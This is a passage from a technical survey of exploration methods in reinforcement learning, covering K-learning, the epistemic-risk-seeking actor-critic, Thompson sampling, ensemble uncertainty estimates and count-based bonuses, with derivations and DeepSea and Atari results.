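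The theorem assumes mean rewards between 0 and 1 with independent priors, reward noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and independent Dirichlet priors on the transitions. It also "unrolls" time, treating the same place at steps 2 and 5 as two separate states. The agent then cannot return to a state within an episode, so the current reward is independent of everything that follows, as additivity requires. But what the agent learns about the ridge at step 2 doesn't inform its beliefs about the ridge at step 5. Unrolling multiplies the number of states by L and the regret bound by √L.

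The guarantee describes how fast regret grows, but gives little information about a run of realistic length. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret can never exceed T. With 50-step episodes, 50 states, two actions and σ = 1, the theorem's bound drops below T only after about 12 million episodes.

### Choosing τ by convex optimisation

Instead of following the schedule, the agent can search for the τ that gives the tightest bound in the current episode:

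minimise E J₁(s₁) over τ ≥ 0 and K, subject to Kₗ(s, a) ≥ the right-hand side of the K-value equation.

Minimising pushes the K-values down until the constraints hold with equality. The problem is jointly convex in τ and K because both τ log Σ exp(K/τ) and the bonus are. Any local minimum is therefore global, and standard solvers for exponential cone programs can handle the problem. If there is no uncertainty, the best τ is zero and the problem becomes the standard linear program for solving an MDP.

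O'Donoghue also derives the dual problem, in which the agent chooses the probabilities of visiting each state and action. It maximises its expected return plus the bound on its regret in that episode, with τ set to make the bound as small as possible. This shows why the optimised version satisfies the same theorem. Its τ minimises the bound in every episode, so the total bound cannot be larger than under the schedule. Unlike the scheduled policy, the optimised one depends only on the posterior and not on how many episodes have passed.

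### Experiments in small problems

The main test is DeepSea, an L × L grid with one valuable cell in the bottom right corner. The agent starts at the top left, moves down one row per step, and chooses left or right each time. Moving right gives a small negative reward on average, but the agent must move right at every step to reach the valuable cell. An agent that chooses at random succeeds in about one episode in 2ᴸ.

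In the published version, O'Donoghue measured how many episodes each method needed before it had reached the reward in at least 10% of its episodes so far. He averaged over five runs and stopped after 100,000 episodes. An agent that took its estimated best action but acted at random 10% of the time failed on grids larger than 6 × 6, and soft Q-learning, which has no bonus for uncertainty, failed on grids larger than 14 × 14. K-learning and Thompson sampling needed the fewest episodes as the grid grew, and optimising τ worked slightly better than the schedule. In one run on a 50 × 50 grid, K-learning had not found the reward by episode 300 but already assigned a high value to the unvisited region around it. By episode 1,000, K-learning was collecting the reward consistently, while soft Q-learning had not got halfway across the grid.

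The 2019 text uses a harder version of the grid, in which moving right sometimes fails. The table gives each method's regret as a multiple of the lowest. Here, Thompson sampling draws a whole MDP from the posterior in each episode, and RLSVI approximates this with randomly perturbed value estimates. UCBVI and UCRL2 use confidence intervals to add optimism.

| Method | 10 × 10 grid | 30 × 30 grid |
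|---|---|---|
| K-learning, optimised τ | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| K-learning, scheduled τ | 2.45 | 1.21 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| RLSVI | 6.18 | 7.05 |
| Greedy with 5% random actions | 31.82 | 6.12 |
| UCBVI | 37.01 | 7.08 |
| UCRL2 | 40.86 | 6.70 |

Thompson sampling did best on the small grid and K-learning on the large one. Five runs per method are weak evidence for ranking the two, and O'Donoghue does not claim that K-learning is better in general. On the large grid, the other four methods all had 6 to 7 times K-learning's regret, including the one that explores by random actions, so probably none of them had learned to reach the reward reliably.

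The experiments presumably used smaller constants than the theorem does. With σ = 1, the theorem's schedule gives τ ≈ 27 at episode 1,000 on the 50 × 50 grid. At that temperature, the final reward of 1 would make the winning path only 4% more likely than an equally familiar path without a reward, which is too small a difference for any agent to solve the task.

O'Donoghue also compared methods on a ten-armed bandit problem over 100,000 rounds, averaging over 100 runs. When the agent's prior and noise model were correct, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, followed by K-learning with optimised τ, K-learning with the schedule, and an upper-confidence-bound method. In another test, half the arms had mean rewards centred on 0 and half on 3, but the agents' prior had the two groups reversed. Thompson sampling did very badly, while K-learning did only slightly worse than before and matched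 the confidence-bound method, which uses no prior. When the rewards were noisier than the agents' model assumed, Thompson sampling's regret appeared to grow linearly, and K-learning was again much less affected. A likely reason is that K-learning's bound overstates the value of uncertain arms, so it explores more than its posterior justifies and collects more data that can correct the posterior.

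### Soft Q-learning and "RL as inference"

Removing the bonus from the K-value equation and fixing τ gives soft Q-learning. It keeps the soft maximum and the Boltzmann policy, and belongs to a popular family of methods that reward the agent for high entropy. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that this kind of reinforcement learning is equivalent to exact probabilistic inference if transitions are deterministic and to approximate inference if they are random. This approach, known as "RL as inference", introduces a variable for whether an action is optimal, makes the probability that it is optimal proportional to exp(reward/τ), and then infers a policy.

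*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) objects that the resulting "posterior" generally has little to do with the agent's real probability that an action is optimal. The method scores an action by exp(E[r]/τ), which depends only on the action's mean reward. K-learning scores it by an upper bound on E exp(Q⋆/τ), which also depends on the spread of the posterior. The two differ only in whether the agent averages before or after taking the exponential.

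The counterexample has N actions and one-step episodes. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. The other actions each give slightly less than 1. The sensible plan is to try action 2 once, then keep choosing it if it gives 2 and switch to action 1 if it gives −2. This plan has a Bayesian regret of 1.5, because half the time the first try gives −2 when action 1 would have given 1.

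Action 2 has a mean of 0, so soft Q-learning ranks it last. With 100 actions, the agent tries it about once in 270 rounds at τ = 1 and about once in 14,600 at τ = 0.2. Raising τ brings the agent closer to choosing uniformly, but even an agent that chooses uniformly needs 100 rounds on average to try action 2. The agent's regret therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of actions, even though the additional actions are of no interest.

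Under K-learning, the score of action 2 is ½exp(2/τ) + ½exp(−2/τ). With 100 actions, the best τ is about 0.13, and the agent tries action 2 with probability 92%. With 1,000 actions, the probability is 94%, so the extra actions don't make the agent less likely to try action 2. Trying action 2 once removes all the uncertainty, after which τ is zero and the agent takes the best action every time. O'Donoghue and colleagues report a Bayesian regret of 2 for Thompson sampling and at most 2.2 for K-learning, however many actions there are.

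The difference grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) describes a chain whose last state gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each step along the chain gives a small negative reward, and the agent can leave at any point for a certain reward of 0. Soft Q-learning stays on the chain with probability one half at each step, so it needs on the order of 2ᴸ episodes to reach the end of a chain of length L.

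In a similar task with 49 choices between left and right, only going right every time leads to the unknown reward, and every other sequence returns 0. Ignoring the small costs, all 2⁴⁹ sequences have the same mean return, so soft Q-learning picks among them uniformly at any temperature. For K-learning, the best τ is about 0.026. At that value, the certainty equivalent of the final reward is 0.98, and the agent goes right all the way in 98% of episodes. At τ = 0.1, the certainty equivalent would still be 0.93, but there are so many other sequences that the agent would almost never reach the end. The same entropy effect makes a fixed temperature more harmful as tasks get longer.

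Soft Q-learning does perform well on many tasks. O'Donoghue and colleagues say this is because exploration is often not the bottleneck, and note that such methods are easy to implement and combine well with neural networks. Boltzmann exploration can also have guarantees if the temperature falls over time. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) proves regret bounds for a version whose temperature falls like 1/log n, where n is the number of steps so far. The probability of choosing an action whose estimated value is Δ below the best then falls like a power of n, with an exponent proportional to Δ, so the agent keeps trying actions with low estimates for a long time. But it still chooses actions by estimated value alone, so it treats an action tried a thousand times the same as an untried one with the same estimate.

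### K-learning and Thompson sampling

O'Donoghue and colleagues also prove a result about how far K-learning can be from Thompson sampling. Let p be the true posterior probabilities that each action is optimal in some state, and let π be the K-learning policy there. Then

J ≥ E V⋆ + τ KL(p ‖ π),

where KL(p ‖ π) = Σₐ p(a) log(p(a)/π(a)) measures how different the two distributions are. The looseness of the bound, J − E V⋆, therefore limits the difference. In the two-arm example, it limits KL(p ‖ π) to 0.63, while the actual value is 0.14. The direction of the KL divergence matters because it becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to an action that might be optimal. K-learning therefore cannot rule out such an action.

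The practical difference is that Thompson sampling is optimistic only when it happens to draw a favourable MDP, while K-learning is optimistic in every episode. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, show that this matters against an opponent. Their example is a game in which the learner picks a column, the opponent picks a row, and the learner receives the number in that cell:

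| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | r | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | −1 |

The learner believes that r is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In fact it is 1, and the opponent knows this and always plays row 2. Half the time, Thompson sampling draws r = −1 and mixes the two columns equally, so it gets −1 whenever it picks column 2. It loses an average of 0.25 per round. The opponent never plays row 1, so the learner never discovers r and keeps losing at this rate forever. In a problem without an opponent, a pessimistic draw does less damage, because Thompson sampling can have high regret in a round only if it is learning something about the best action.

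K-learning values r above its mean of 0 in every round, so it always plays column 1 and loses nothing. For games with m rows, k columns and rewards between 0 and 1, O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that its Bayesian regret is of order √(mkT) up to logarithmic factors, whatever the opponent does. A confidence-bound method has a similar worst-case guarantee.

K-learning also uses a single policy in each episode instead of drawing one at random, and that policy changes gradually. If τ stays the same, the new probability of each action is the old one multiplied by exp(ΔK/τ) and rescaled, where ΔK is the change in the action's K-value. O'Donoghue suggested that a neural network could track this slowly changing policy without re-solving the whole problem before every episode, and he later used the idea to build an actor-critic version.

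## Risk-seeking with neural networks

K-learning computes an optimistic value for every state and action before each episode. This is feasible on a grid of a few thousand cells but not in a video game, where the agent may never see the same screen twice. A neural network can apply what it has learned about one state to similar ones, but an agent that uses one cannot solve the K-value equation exactly and lacks the exact posterior the equation requires. In 2023, O'Donoghue adapted K-learning to this setting with the epistemic-risk-seeking actor-critic (ERSAC). An actor-critic agent learns a policy (the actor) and an estimate of the value still to come (the critic), and adjusts both slightly after each batch of experience.

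### A game between the policy and τ

The K-value equation assumes that the agent follows the Boltzmann policy, but any policy π has a risk-seeking value:

J_τ(π) = E Σₗ [ r̄(sₗ, aₗ) + σ²(sₗ, aₗ)/2τ + τ H(π(sₗ)) ].

The expectation runs over the states and actions that π visits if the transition probabilities equal their posterior means. Here σ² covers everything the agent doesn't know about an action, including where it leads. For a fixed τ, the K-learning policy maximises J_τ(π), and the best τ is the one that makes this maximum as small as possible. ERSAC therefore looks for the solution of

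max over π, min over τ, of J_τ(π).

This is a zero-sum game between two players, a neural network that chooses the policy and a single number τ. The network follows the gradient of J upwards and τ follows it downwards:

Policy: E Σₗ [ K(sₗ, aₗ) ∇log π(aₗ | sₗ) + τ ∇H(π(sₗ)) ]

Risk parameter: E Σₗ [ H(π(sₗ)) − σ²(sₗ, aₗ)/2τ² ]

The policy gradient makes actions with high K-values more likely, while its entropy term keeps the policy from settling on one action too early. The τ gradient is the policy's entropy minus an uncertainty term. In the earlier two-arm example, the arms have means of 0.5 and 0.3 and variances of 0.01 and 0.25. If the agent plays both arms equally often, the entropy is 0.69 and the average variance is 0.13. At τ = 1 the gradient is 0.69 − 0.065 ≈ 0.63, so the agent lowers τ. At τ = 0.2 it is 0.69 − 1.63 ≈ −0.93, so the agent raises τ. The two terms are equal at τ = 0.31.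 As the policy shifts towards the uncertain arm, this balance point moves to 0.34, the K-learning solution.

Both gradients are averages over what the policy itself visits, so the same episodes supply the data for both. The changes to an ordinary actor-critic are small. ERSAC adds the bonus σ²/2τ to the reward, learns τ, and uses τ as the weight on entropy, which other agents usually hold at a constant. (The published pseudocode has the wrong sign on the entropy term. Anyone who followed it literally would get a policy that becomes less random.)

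### What the guarantee covers

The theory rests on splitting the bound on an episode's regret into two parts. With J⋆_τ for the maximum of J_τ over all policies,

Regret ≤ [J⋆_τ − J_τ(π)] + [J_τ(π) − E V(π)].

O'Donoghue calls the first bracket the distance because it equals τ times the KL divergence between π and the K-learning policy, summed over the steps. The second bracket is the optimism, the part of the risk-seeking value that comes from bonuses and entropy. The policy player minimises the distance and the τ player minimises the optimism.

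Solving the game doesn't minimise the bound for the current episode. In the two-arm example at τ = 0.34, the K-learning policy has a distance of 0 and an optimism of 0.46. The greedy policy, which always plays the first arm, has a distance of 0.32 and an optimism of 0.015, so its total is lower. The benefit of solving the game comes in later episodes. Each visit to an action shrinks its bonus, so with the best τ in each episode, the optimism adds up to at most order σ√(SAT) over T steps, whatever policies the agent follows. The greedy policy's distance doesn't shrink, because it never plays the second arm and so never reduces that arm's variance.

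If the agent could solve the game exactly over all possible policies in every episode, the distance would be zero and Bayesian regret would be of order σ√(SAT), up to logarithmic factors. Taking σ of order L recovers the K-learning bound. The proof assumes that J⋆_τ is at least the expected value of the best policy, and that the max and the min can be swapped, which holds if the set of policies is convex.

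If the set of policies is less flexible but always contains one within a KL divergence of ε/τ of the K-learning policy in every state, the bound gains a term of εT. This term is linear in T, so the agent could keep losing up to ε per step forever without violating the bound.

In practice, ERSAC has no known regret guarantee, because it takes noisy gradient steps instead of solving the game. The policies a neural network can represent also don't generally form a convex set. The agent also has to estimate σ. In the experiments, the network had extra outputs that each predicted the reward, and the agent used the variance of their predictions as σ². These outputs predict only the immediate reward, so σ reflects uncertainty about transitions indirectly, through differences between their predictions for actions the agent has seldom tried.

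### DeepSea and Atari

The main test was again DeepSea, the grid from the K-learning experiments. This time the agents learned with a neural network, which received their location as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the cell. The actions that moved the agent left and right varied from cell to cell, so no agent could succeed by repeating one action.

| Agent | Approximate depth at which it stopped solving the grid |
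|---|---|
| Plain actor-critic | 14 |
| Actor-critic with a tuned bonus proportional to σ | 50 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 50 |
| ERSAC | Still solving at 100, the deepest in this comparison |

Bootstrapped DQN (Osband et al., 2016) approximates Thompson sampling. It trains several deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate action values, each on a different random part of the data. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one network at random and takes the actions that network rates highest until the episode ends. As *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) explains, uncertainty about an action becomes variance in its sampled value, so an uncertain action sometimes looks best. Keeping the same network for the whole episode lets the agent carry out a long plan to reach a state that the network rates highly.

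O'Donoghue ran Bootstrapped DQN with ten networks. It learned small grids much faster than ERSAC because it reused old data heavily, but it failed abruptly at around depth 50. That may not be a hard limit, because Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used 20 networks and up to 500,000 episodes, and their agent kept working on grids up to size 60, the largest they tried. Its learning time grew roughly as the cube of the grid size.

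ERSAC's learning time grew roughly with the square of the grid's depth. At depth 250, it reached the goal within a million episodes on 99 of 100 random seeds, after O'Donoghue adjusted two settings for the longer episodes. An agent acting at random would need about 10⁷⁵ episodes. As of 2023, he knew of no other deep reinforcement learning algorithm that had solved such a deep grid.

A well-chosen fixed τ worked as well as the learned one, but small deviations from it made the agent much less reliable. Learning τ worked from a wide range of starting values. The critic also had to learn from long stretches of experience. With one-step stretches, ERSAC was only slightly better than the plain actor-critic. With five steps it solved more than 60% of the grids up to depth 100, and with 25 steps it solved nearly all of them.

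Adding replay, which means storing past experience and learning from it repeatedly, made ERSAC about four times as data-efficient but a little less reliable. At depth 100, ERSAC reached the goal on 93 of 100 seeds with replay and 99 without it.

O'Donoghue then compared ERSAC with an actor-critic on 57 Atari games, with replay for both agents and five seeds per game. He tuned their shared settings for the baseline. ERSAC reached the baseline's peak median score, relative to human players, in about 1.8 times fewer frames. Of seven games known for hard exploration, ERSAC did better in four, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where hundreds of steps can pass between rewards. Because the baseline used a fixed entropy weight of 0.02, the agents differed in both the bonus and the entropy weight, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Both agents were far simpler than the best Atari agents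 of the time.

### What DeepSea leaves out

DeepSea tests only whether an agent can carry out a long sequence of unrewarding steps to reach something unknown. Several methods can do this when the agent has an exact posterior, including K-learning and Thompson sampling. *Delightful Exploration* (2026) reports another that matches or beats Thompson sampling on grids small enough to store in a table.

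The figure of 10⁷⁵ makes the test look harder than it is. At depth 100 the agent can reach only 5,050 cells, so an agent that visited one new cell per episode would cover them all in 5,050 episodes. The number of episodes needed this way grows quadratically with depth. Because visiting every cell is enough, the agent doesn't have to weigh one unknown against another.

The one-hot input also removes most of the difficulty of using a neural network. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) observe in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* that one-hot inputs make almost any random function a useful signal of novelty. No two cells have similar inputs, so the network cannot treat a new cell as an old one. Camera images and joint angles, however, can be similar for different states.

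Finally, the standard grid contains no randomness, so an agent that mistook noise for ignorance would do no worse on it. *EUBRL* describes a stochastic version in which each move towards the treasure fails with probability 1/N on an N × N grid. At N = 50, even a perfect policy succeeds in only about 36% of episodes. DeepSea episodes also have a fixed length, so an agent cannot spend unlimited time on a distraction.

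### Ensembles with randomized priors

In a deep agent, most of the difficulty is in estimating σ. The usual estimate is the disagreement among the members of an ensemble, but starting them from different random weights does not always make them disagree. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) prove this for linear regression in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*. If every member minimises the same loss and that loss has a single minimum, they all reach the same solution, so their disagreement is zero.

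Two ingredients fix the problem in the linear case. One is to anchor each member to its own draw from the prior, as described earlier, and the other is to add random noise to its training targets. Suppose the agent wants to learn one mean reward θ, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, from n rewards yᵢ with noise of variance 1. Member m draws θ̃ₘ from the prior and noise zᵢₘ for each reward, and fits

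θₘ = (θ̃ₘ + Σᵢ (yᵢ + zᵢₘ))/(n + 1).

The n + 1 random draws in the numerator each have variance 1 across members, so θₘ has variance (n + 1)/(n + 1)² = 1/(n + 1), which is exactly the posterior variance. Without the noise, the variance would be 1/(n + 1)², which after 99 rewards is 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The ensemble would still start out diverse, but the bonus would shrink too quickly.

For neural networks, Osband and colleagues add a fixed random function to each member of an ensemble. Member k predicts f_k(x) + p_k(x), where p_k is a randomly initialised network that never changes and f_k is a network trained to make the sum fit the data. Where there are data, f_k cancels p_k and the members agree. Elsewhere, training has not made f_k cancel p_k, so the members usually differ.

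The prior matters most before the agent has seen any reward. Without one, every ensemble member can fit the data by predicting zero everywhere, and the agent has no reason to go anywhere new. On DeepSea, Osband and colleagues compared three versions of Bootstrapped DQN. The first had no prior, the second pulled each member's weights towards their random starting values, and the third used the added prior functions. All three beat random exploration, but only the third scaled to large grids. The third was also the only one to learn a cartpole task in which the agent must swing a hanging pole upright, is penalised for every movement and gets no reward until the pole is balanced.

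ERSAC uses the same kind of ensemble to predict rewards, but if the agent draws fresh noise each time it replays an old reward, the noise averages out. In the example above, after 99 rewards replayed a thousand times each, the members' variance would be 0.00011, almost the same as with no noise. O'Donoghue therefore draws the noise once, when the agent first sees the reward, and stores it with the reward. The uncertainty then falls with the number of real observations rather than the number of training steps. On DeepSea, replay without the stored noise did worse than no replay.

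### Getting by with one network

An ensemble of 20 networks needs 20 times the memory. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023), in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation*, instead put a Gaussian distribution around the weights of a single network. Their method has three steps:

1. Treat the network as a model of the whole distribution of returns, for example a Gaussian centred on the predicted value.
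2. Approximate the posterior over the weights by a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of n times the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data pin down each weight.
3. Draw weights from this Gaussian and compute the values they imply. The spread of these values is the epistemic uncertainty.

The first step models aleatoric noise only to find out how much each observation reveals about the weights. The full Fisher matrix is too large to store, so the simplest version keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient. The more a weight affects the predictions for familiar states, the larger its gradients and the less random variation it gets.

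Schmitt and colleagues tested the method on Bsuite, a set of 468 small task variations, with 30 seeds each. It matched a 20-network Bootstrapped DQN in exploration and nearly matched it in the other categories. On a 30 × 30 DeepSea, it found the treasure in more than 70% of 10,000 episodes. The method is sensitive to apparently minor choices. Its exploration score fell dramatically with the standard ReLU activation, which outputs zero for every negative input. This is probably because ReLU's gradient is also zero for those inputs, which distorts the estimate of the Fisher information.

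*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a method that also needs only one network but puts the prior on the data. At the start of each episode, the agent invents 50 transitions between random cells, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It mixes them with real data using random weights, trains the network briefly on the mixture, and follows it for the whole episode.

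On a 20 × 20 DeepSea grid, this agent learned the best policy in 602 episodes on average, compared with 5,210 for Bootstrapped DQN with 20 networks and randomized priors. Without the invented data, the agent failed on all ten seeds. The full agent solved the 50 × 50 grid in about 1,925 episodes, and its learning time grew roughly as the grid size to the power of 1.45.

These are large improvements, but the design suits DeepSea unusually well. The invented rewards average 0.5, while nearly every real reward in DeepSea is zero or slightly negative, so the agent starts out very optimistic. Real data displace the invented data only to the extent that they differ from the network's predictions. Thousands of unrewarded steps therefore barely reduce the optimism, although under Bayes' rule they would count as evidence against it. In a grid with no treasure, the agent would probably keep searching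 for a very long time.

### Carrying uncertainty back to earlier steps

Deep exploration requires the agent to know about uncertainty in later states, as well as to have a good estimate of σ for each action. Training one state's value distribution to match the next state's does not reliably pass this uncertainty back. Osband and colleagues give the example of a state that always leads to a second state whose value is uncertain. If the agent fits a distribution for the first state by minimising the expected squared difference from an independent draw for the second, the best fit has no spread, so the uncertainty disappears after one step. Bootstrapped DQN avoids this because each ensemble member learns from its own estimate of the next state's value.

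O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, pass the variance back explicitly:

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + Σ π(a′ | s′) P̄(s′ | s, a) u(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states and actions. The local uncertainty ν combines the posterior variance of the mean reward with a term for the unknown transitions. They prove that u is at least the posterior variance of the action's value under the policy π, provided the agent cannot revisit a state within an episode and mean rewards are bounded. Luis and co-authors returned to the problem in 2023 in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*.

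The uncertainty Bellman equation adds variances, whereas many exploration bonuses add standard deviations. Suppose one action leads to a single unknown reward with variance 1, and another leads to a chain of ten unknown rewards, each with variance 0.1. If the rewards are independent, the two totals are equally uncertain. Bonuses based on standard deviation come to 1 for the first action and 10 × 0.32 = 3.2 for the second, so the agent would have to try the second ten times as often before the bonuses were equal. In a simulation where the first action was better, an agent using the equation learned this much sooner than one that added standard deviations.

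ERSAC's bonus σ²/2τ is proportional to the variance and passes through the critic along with the rewards, so it adds up correctly in the same sense. This may be one reason the agent with a bonus proportional to σ did worse on deep grids, though it also lacked a learned τ.

Adding variances is right only if the unknowns are independent. If all ten rewards in the chain were the same unknown number, the standard deviation of their total would be 3.2, which is the sum of their standard deviations. Neural networks share weights between states, so their errors in different states are often related, and it isn't obvious which sum is more accurate. On Atari, replacing random exploration with the uncertainty Bellman equation improved a DQN agent on 51 of 57 games.

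### When the estimate is wrong

ERSAC's guarantee requires J⋆_τ to be an upper bound on the expected value of the best policy, but J⋆_τ can fall below that value if the ensemble underestimates σ. In the two-arm example, if the ensemble estimates a variance of 0.01 for the second arm when the correct value is 0.25, J⋆_τ drops to 0.56, below the true expected maximum of 0.62. The agent then neglects the second arm as if it had already learned about it.

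Ensembles make this kind of mistake in regions between clusters of data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that, on a regression problem, ensemble members agreed closely in these gaps, even with the usual randomized priors. A small random network is close to a straight line over most of its range, so members that fit the data on both sides of a gap also agree in the middle. Priors built from random waves, which vary over a chosen distance, kept the uncertainty high in the gaps.

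They also found that the prior can interfere with learning the value. If the network's prediction is f + g, with g the fixed prior, then f in effect learns from the reward r + γg(s′) − g(s). The terms added to r have the form of bonus that Lidayan and colleagues recommend because it cancels out over time, so they would do no harm if learning were exact. But they act as noise when a network learns approximately from its own estimates. They solved this by learning the reward and the uncertainty with separate networks. A third problem was that the uncertainty keeps changing as the agent explores, and after a while the networks stopped adapting to it. They solved this by partly resetting the networks' weights at intervals.

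With all these changes, their agent covered more of a maze and of a simulated running task than the other methods, and matched the best of them on DeepSea. It also had the highest returns on two harder robot tasks. Thompson sampling with an ensemble did well in the maze but helped little on DeepSea or the running task. The agent propagates the sizes of its residual errors rather than their variances, despite the warning against such sums in the paper on the uncertainty Bellman equation. Propagating the sizes worked better in these tests than propagating the errors with their signs.

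Vashishtha compared uncertainty estimates more directly by training ten models per method on points arranged in a ring, then measuring their uncertainty on the ring and in its empty middle. Of the methods in the table, dropout switches off random parts of a network, and variational inference fits a separate distribution to each weight.

| Method | Uncertainty in the empty middle | Uncertainty on the ring |
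|---|---|---|
| Invented data | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Ensemble with randomized priors | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Variational inference | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Variational inference clearly fails, since it is more confident where it has no data. The order of the other methods is harder to interpret because the problem has no correct value for the middle. Vashishtha drew the invented targets from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, although the true function stays between −1 and 1. A narrower distribution would presumably have given a lower figure.

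A more accurate posterior does not necessarily make a better agent, because the prior and the noise model behind it may be wrong. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) sampled the weights of Q-networks from a posterior. Artificially narrowing that posterior improved the agent on small Atari-like games, although in theory it should make the agent worse. Even on DeepSea, an ensemble of single best estimates did better than samples from the full posterior.

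One cause was the standard Gaussian prior on the weights. Trained networks had more extreme weights than a Gaussian would produce, and switching to a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, improved the agent significantly with almost no overhead. The standard assumption that prediction errors are Gaussian also failed a statistical test in every environment tested. But the agent did much worse when given an error distribution fitted to an already trained agent, probably because the sharply peaked distribution made training unstable. In his thesis, *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Vaart (2026) adds that ensembles sampled from a posterior do explore in a directed way, but not always more efficiently than ordinary ones.

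An estimate of σ can also reflect noise in the data instead of the agent's ignorance. Osband and colleagues prove that the spread of dropout's predictions, for example, is the same whether the agent has seen a set of data once or a thousand times, so a bonus based on it never shrinks. Ensembles that predict the mean reward do better, because their members converge on the mean however noisy the rewards are.

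But the artificial noise on their targets has to match the real noise. O'Donoghue used a noise variance of 0.1 for every stored reward. If the rewards of some action had a variance of 1, the members' spread after many visits would be about a tenth of what it should be, and the agent would stop trying that action too soon. Dwaracherla and colleagues show that in the linear case an ensemble can match the exact posterior if its noise varies from place to place as the real noise does, but this requires knowing how noisy each place is. Rewards in the standard DeepSea have no noise, so ERSAC's results there are little evidence of how it would perform with noisy rewards.

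## Bonuses, posterior quantiles and posterior samples

An agent with a good estimate of its epistemic uncertainty still has to decide how to use that estimate. K-learning and ERSAC turn it into a bonus of σ²/(2τ). Other agents count visits, score each action by a high quantile of the posterior, act on a random sample from the posterior, or weigh information directly against regret.

### Counting visits

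The simplest bonuses depend on n, the number of times the agent has tried an action, and need no posterior. MBIE-EB adds a bonus proportional to 1/√n, and BEB adds one proportional to 1/n. O'Donoghue compares them with scheduled K-learning, whose bonus in episode t is proportional to √t/n. This comparison leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Bonus | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
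| 1/√n | 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 1/n | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| √t/n at t = 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| √t/n at t = 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

The average of n noisy rewards typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so a bonus of 1/n soon becomes smaller than the error it should cover. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a coin flip that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55, which the agent doesn't know. With a bonus of 1/n, there is at least a one in ten chance that the agent gives up on the coin within 100 flips. It then never flips the coin again, so n stays the same and the mistake is permanent. BEB's designers accepted this because they wanted to match the Bayes-optimal agent, which can also settle for a worse option. O'Donoghue calls matching that agent a weaker goal than finding the best policy for the MDP at hand.

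Any bonus that depends only on n has this problem to some degree, because it stops changing once the agent stops playing the arm. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms let the bonus grow slowly with time. If the noise is no more spread out than a standard Gaussian, an arm's true mean exceeds its average reward over n plays by more than √(2 log(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ. The agent adds this amount to the average as a bonus, plays the arm with the highest resulting bound, and lowers δ over time. As long as the bounds hold, the chosen arm's bound is at least the best arm's true mean, so the regret in that round is at most about twice the chosen arm's bonus. Summing 1/√n over an arm's first m plays gives at most 2√m, and summing over all A arms after T rounds gives at most 2√(AT). Total regret is therefore at most of order √(AT log T).

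UCB and scheduled K-learning both have good worst-case guarantees, but K-learning's bonus for a neglected action grows much faster, so it wastes more tries when one arm is clearly worse. Suppose two arms differ by 0.5 and σ = 1. At round one million, the worse arm needs about 110 tries for UCB's bonus to fall to the size of that gap, and at round 100 million it needs about 150. With scheduled K-learning, it needs about 310 and 2,700.

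An ensemble can supply a bonus without counts. In *Exploration Driven by an Optimistic Bellman Equation*, Tosatto, D'Eramo and colleagues keep several tables of action values and replace the average value of the next state with its exponential certainty equivalent across the tables. This objective is epistemic risk-seeking and adds a bonus roughly proportional to the variance between tables. On a 50-state chain and two grid tasks, their agent learned faster than one that followed a single randomly chosen table in each episode.

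However, this bonus fades too quickly. Every table moves towards the same target, so an update with learning rate α multiplies the differences between tables by 1 − α. If the learning rates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the variance falls like 1/n², while a posterior variance falls like 1/n. As with the ensembles in the last section, each member needs separate noise in its targets.

### EUBRL: blending the bonus with the reward

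Adding a bonus to an estimated reward still relies on the estimate, even when the agent has almost no data. In *EUBRL*, published in December 2025, Ma and Lee blend the two instead:

r_EUBRL(s, a) = (1 − P_U) r̄(s, a) + P_U E(s, a), with P_U = E(s, a)/E_max.

Here E is a scaling factor η times the sum of the square roots of the epistemic uncertainties about the reward and the transition. E_max is the largest value of E, usually its value under the prior. The agent ignores the estimated reward for an action it knows nothing about, and uses only the estimate when it is certain. It solves the ordinary Bellman equation with the resulting reward and the posterior mean transitions, takes the best action, and updates its posterior.

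The formula comes from "RL as inference". Ma and Lee add a second yes-or-no variable for whether the agent is uncertain about the action. They make the probability that an action is optimal proportional to exp(E) if the agent is uncertain and to exp(r̄) otherwise. Averaging the two logarithms gives the blend, which by Jensen's inequality is a lower bound on the logarithm of the average probability.

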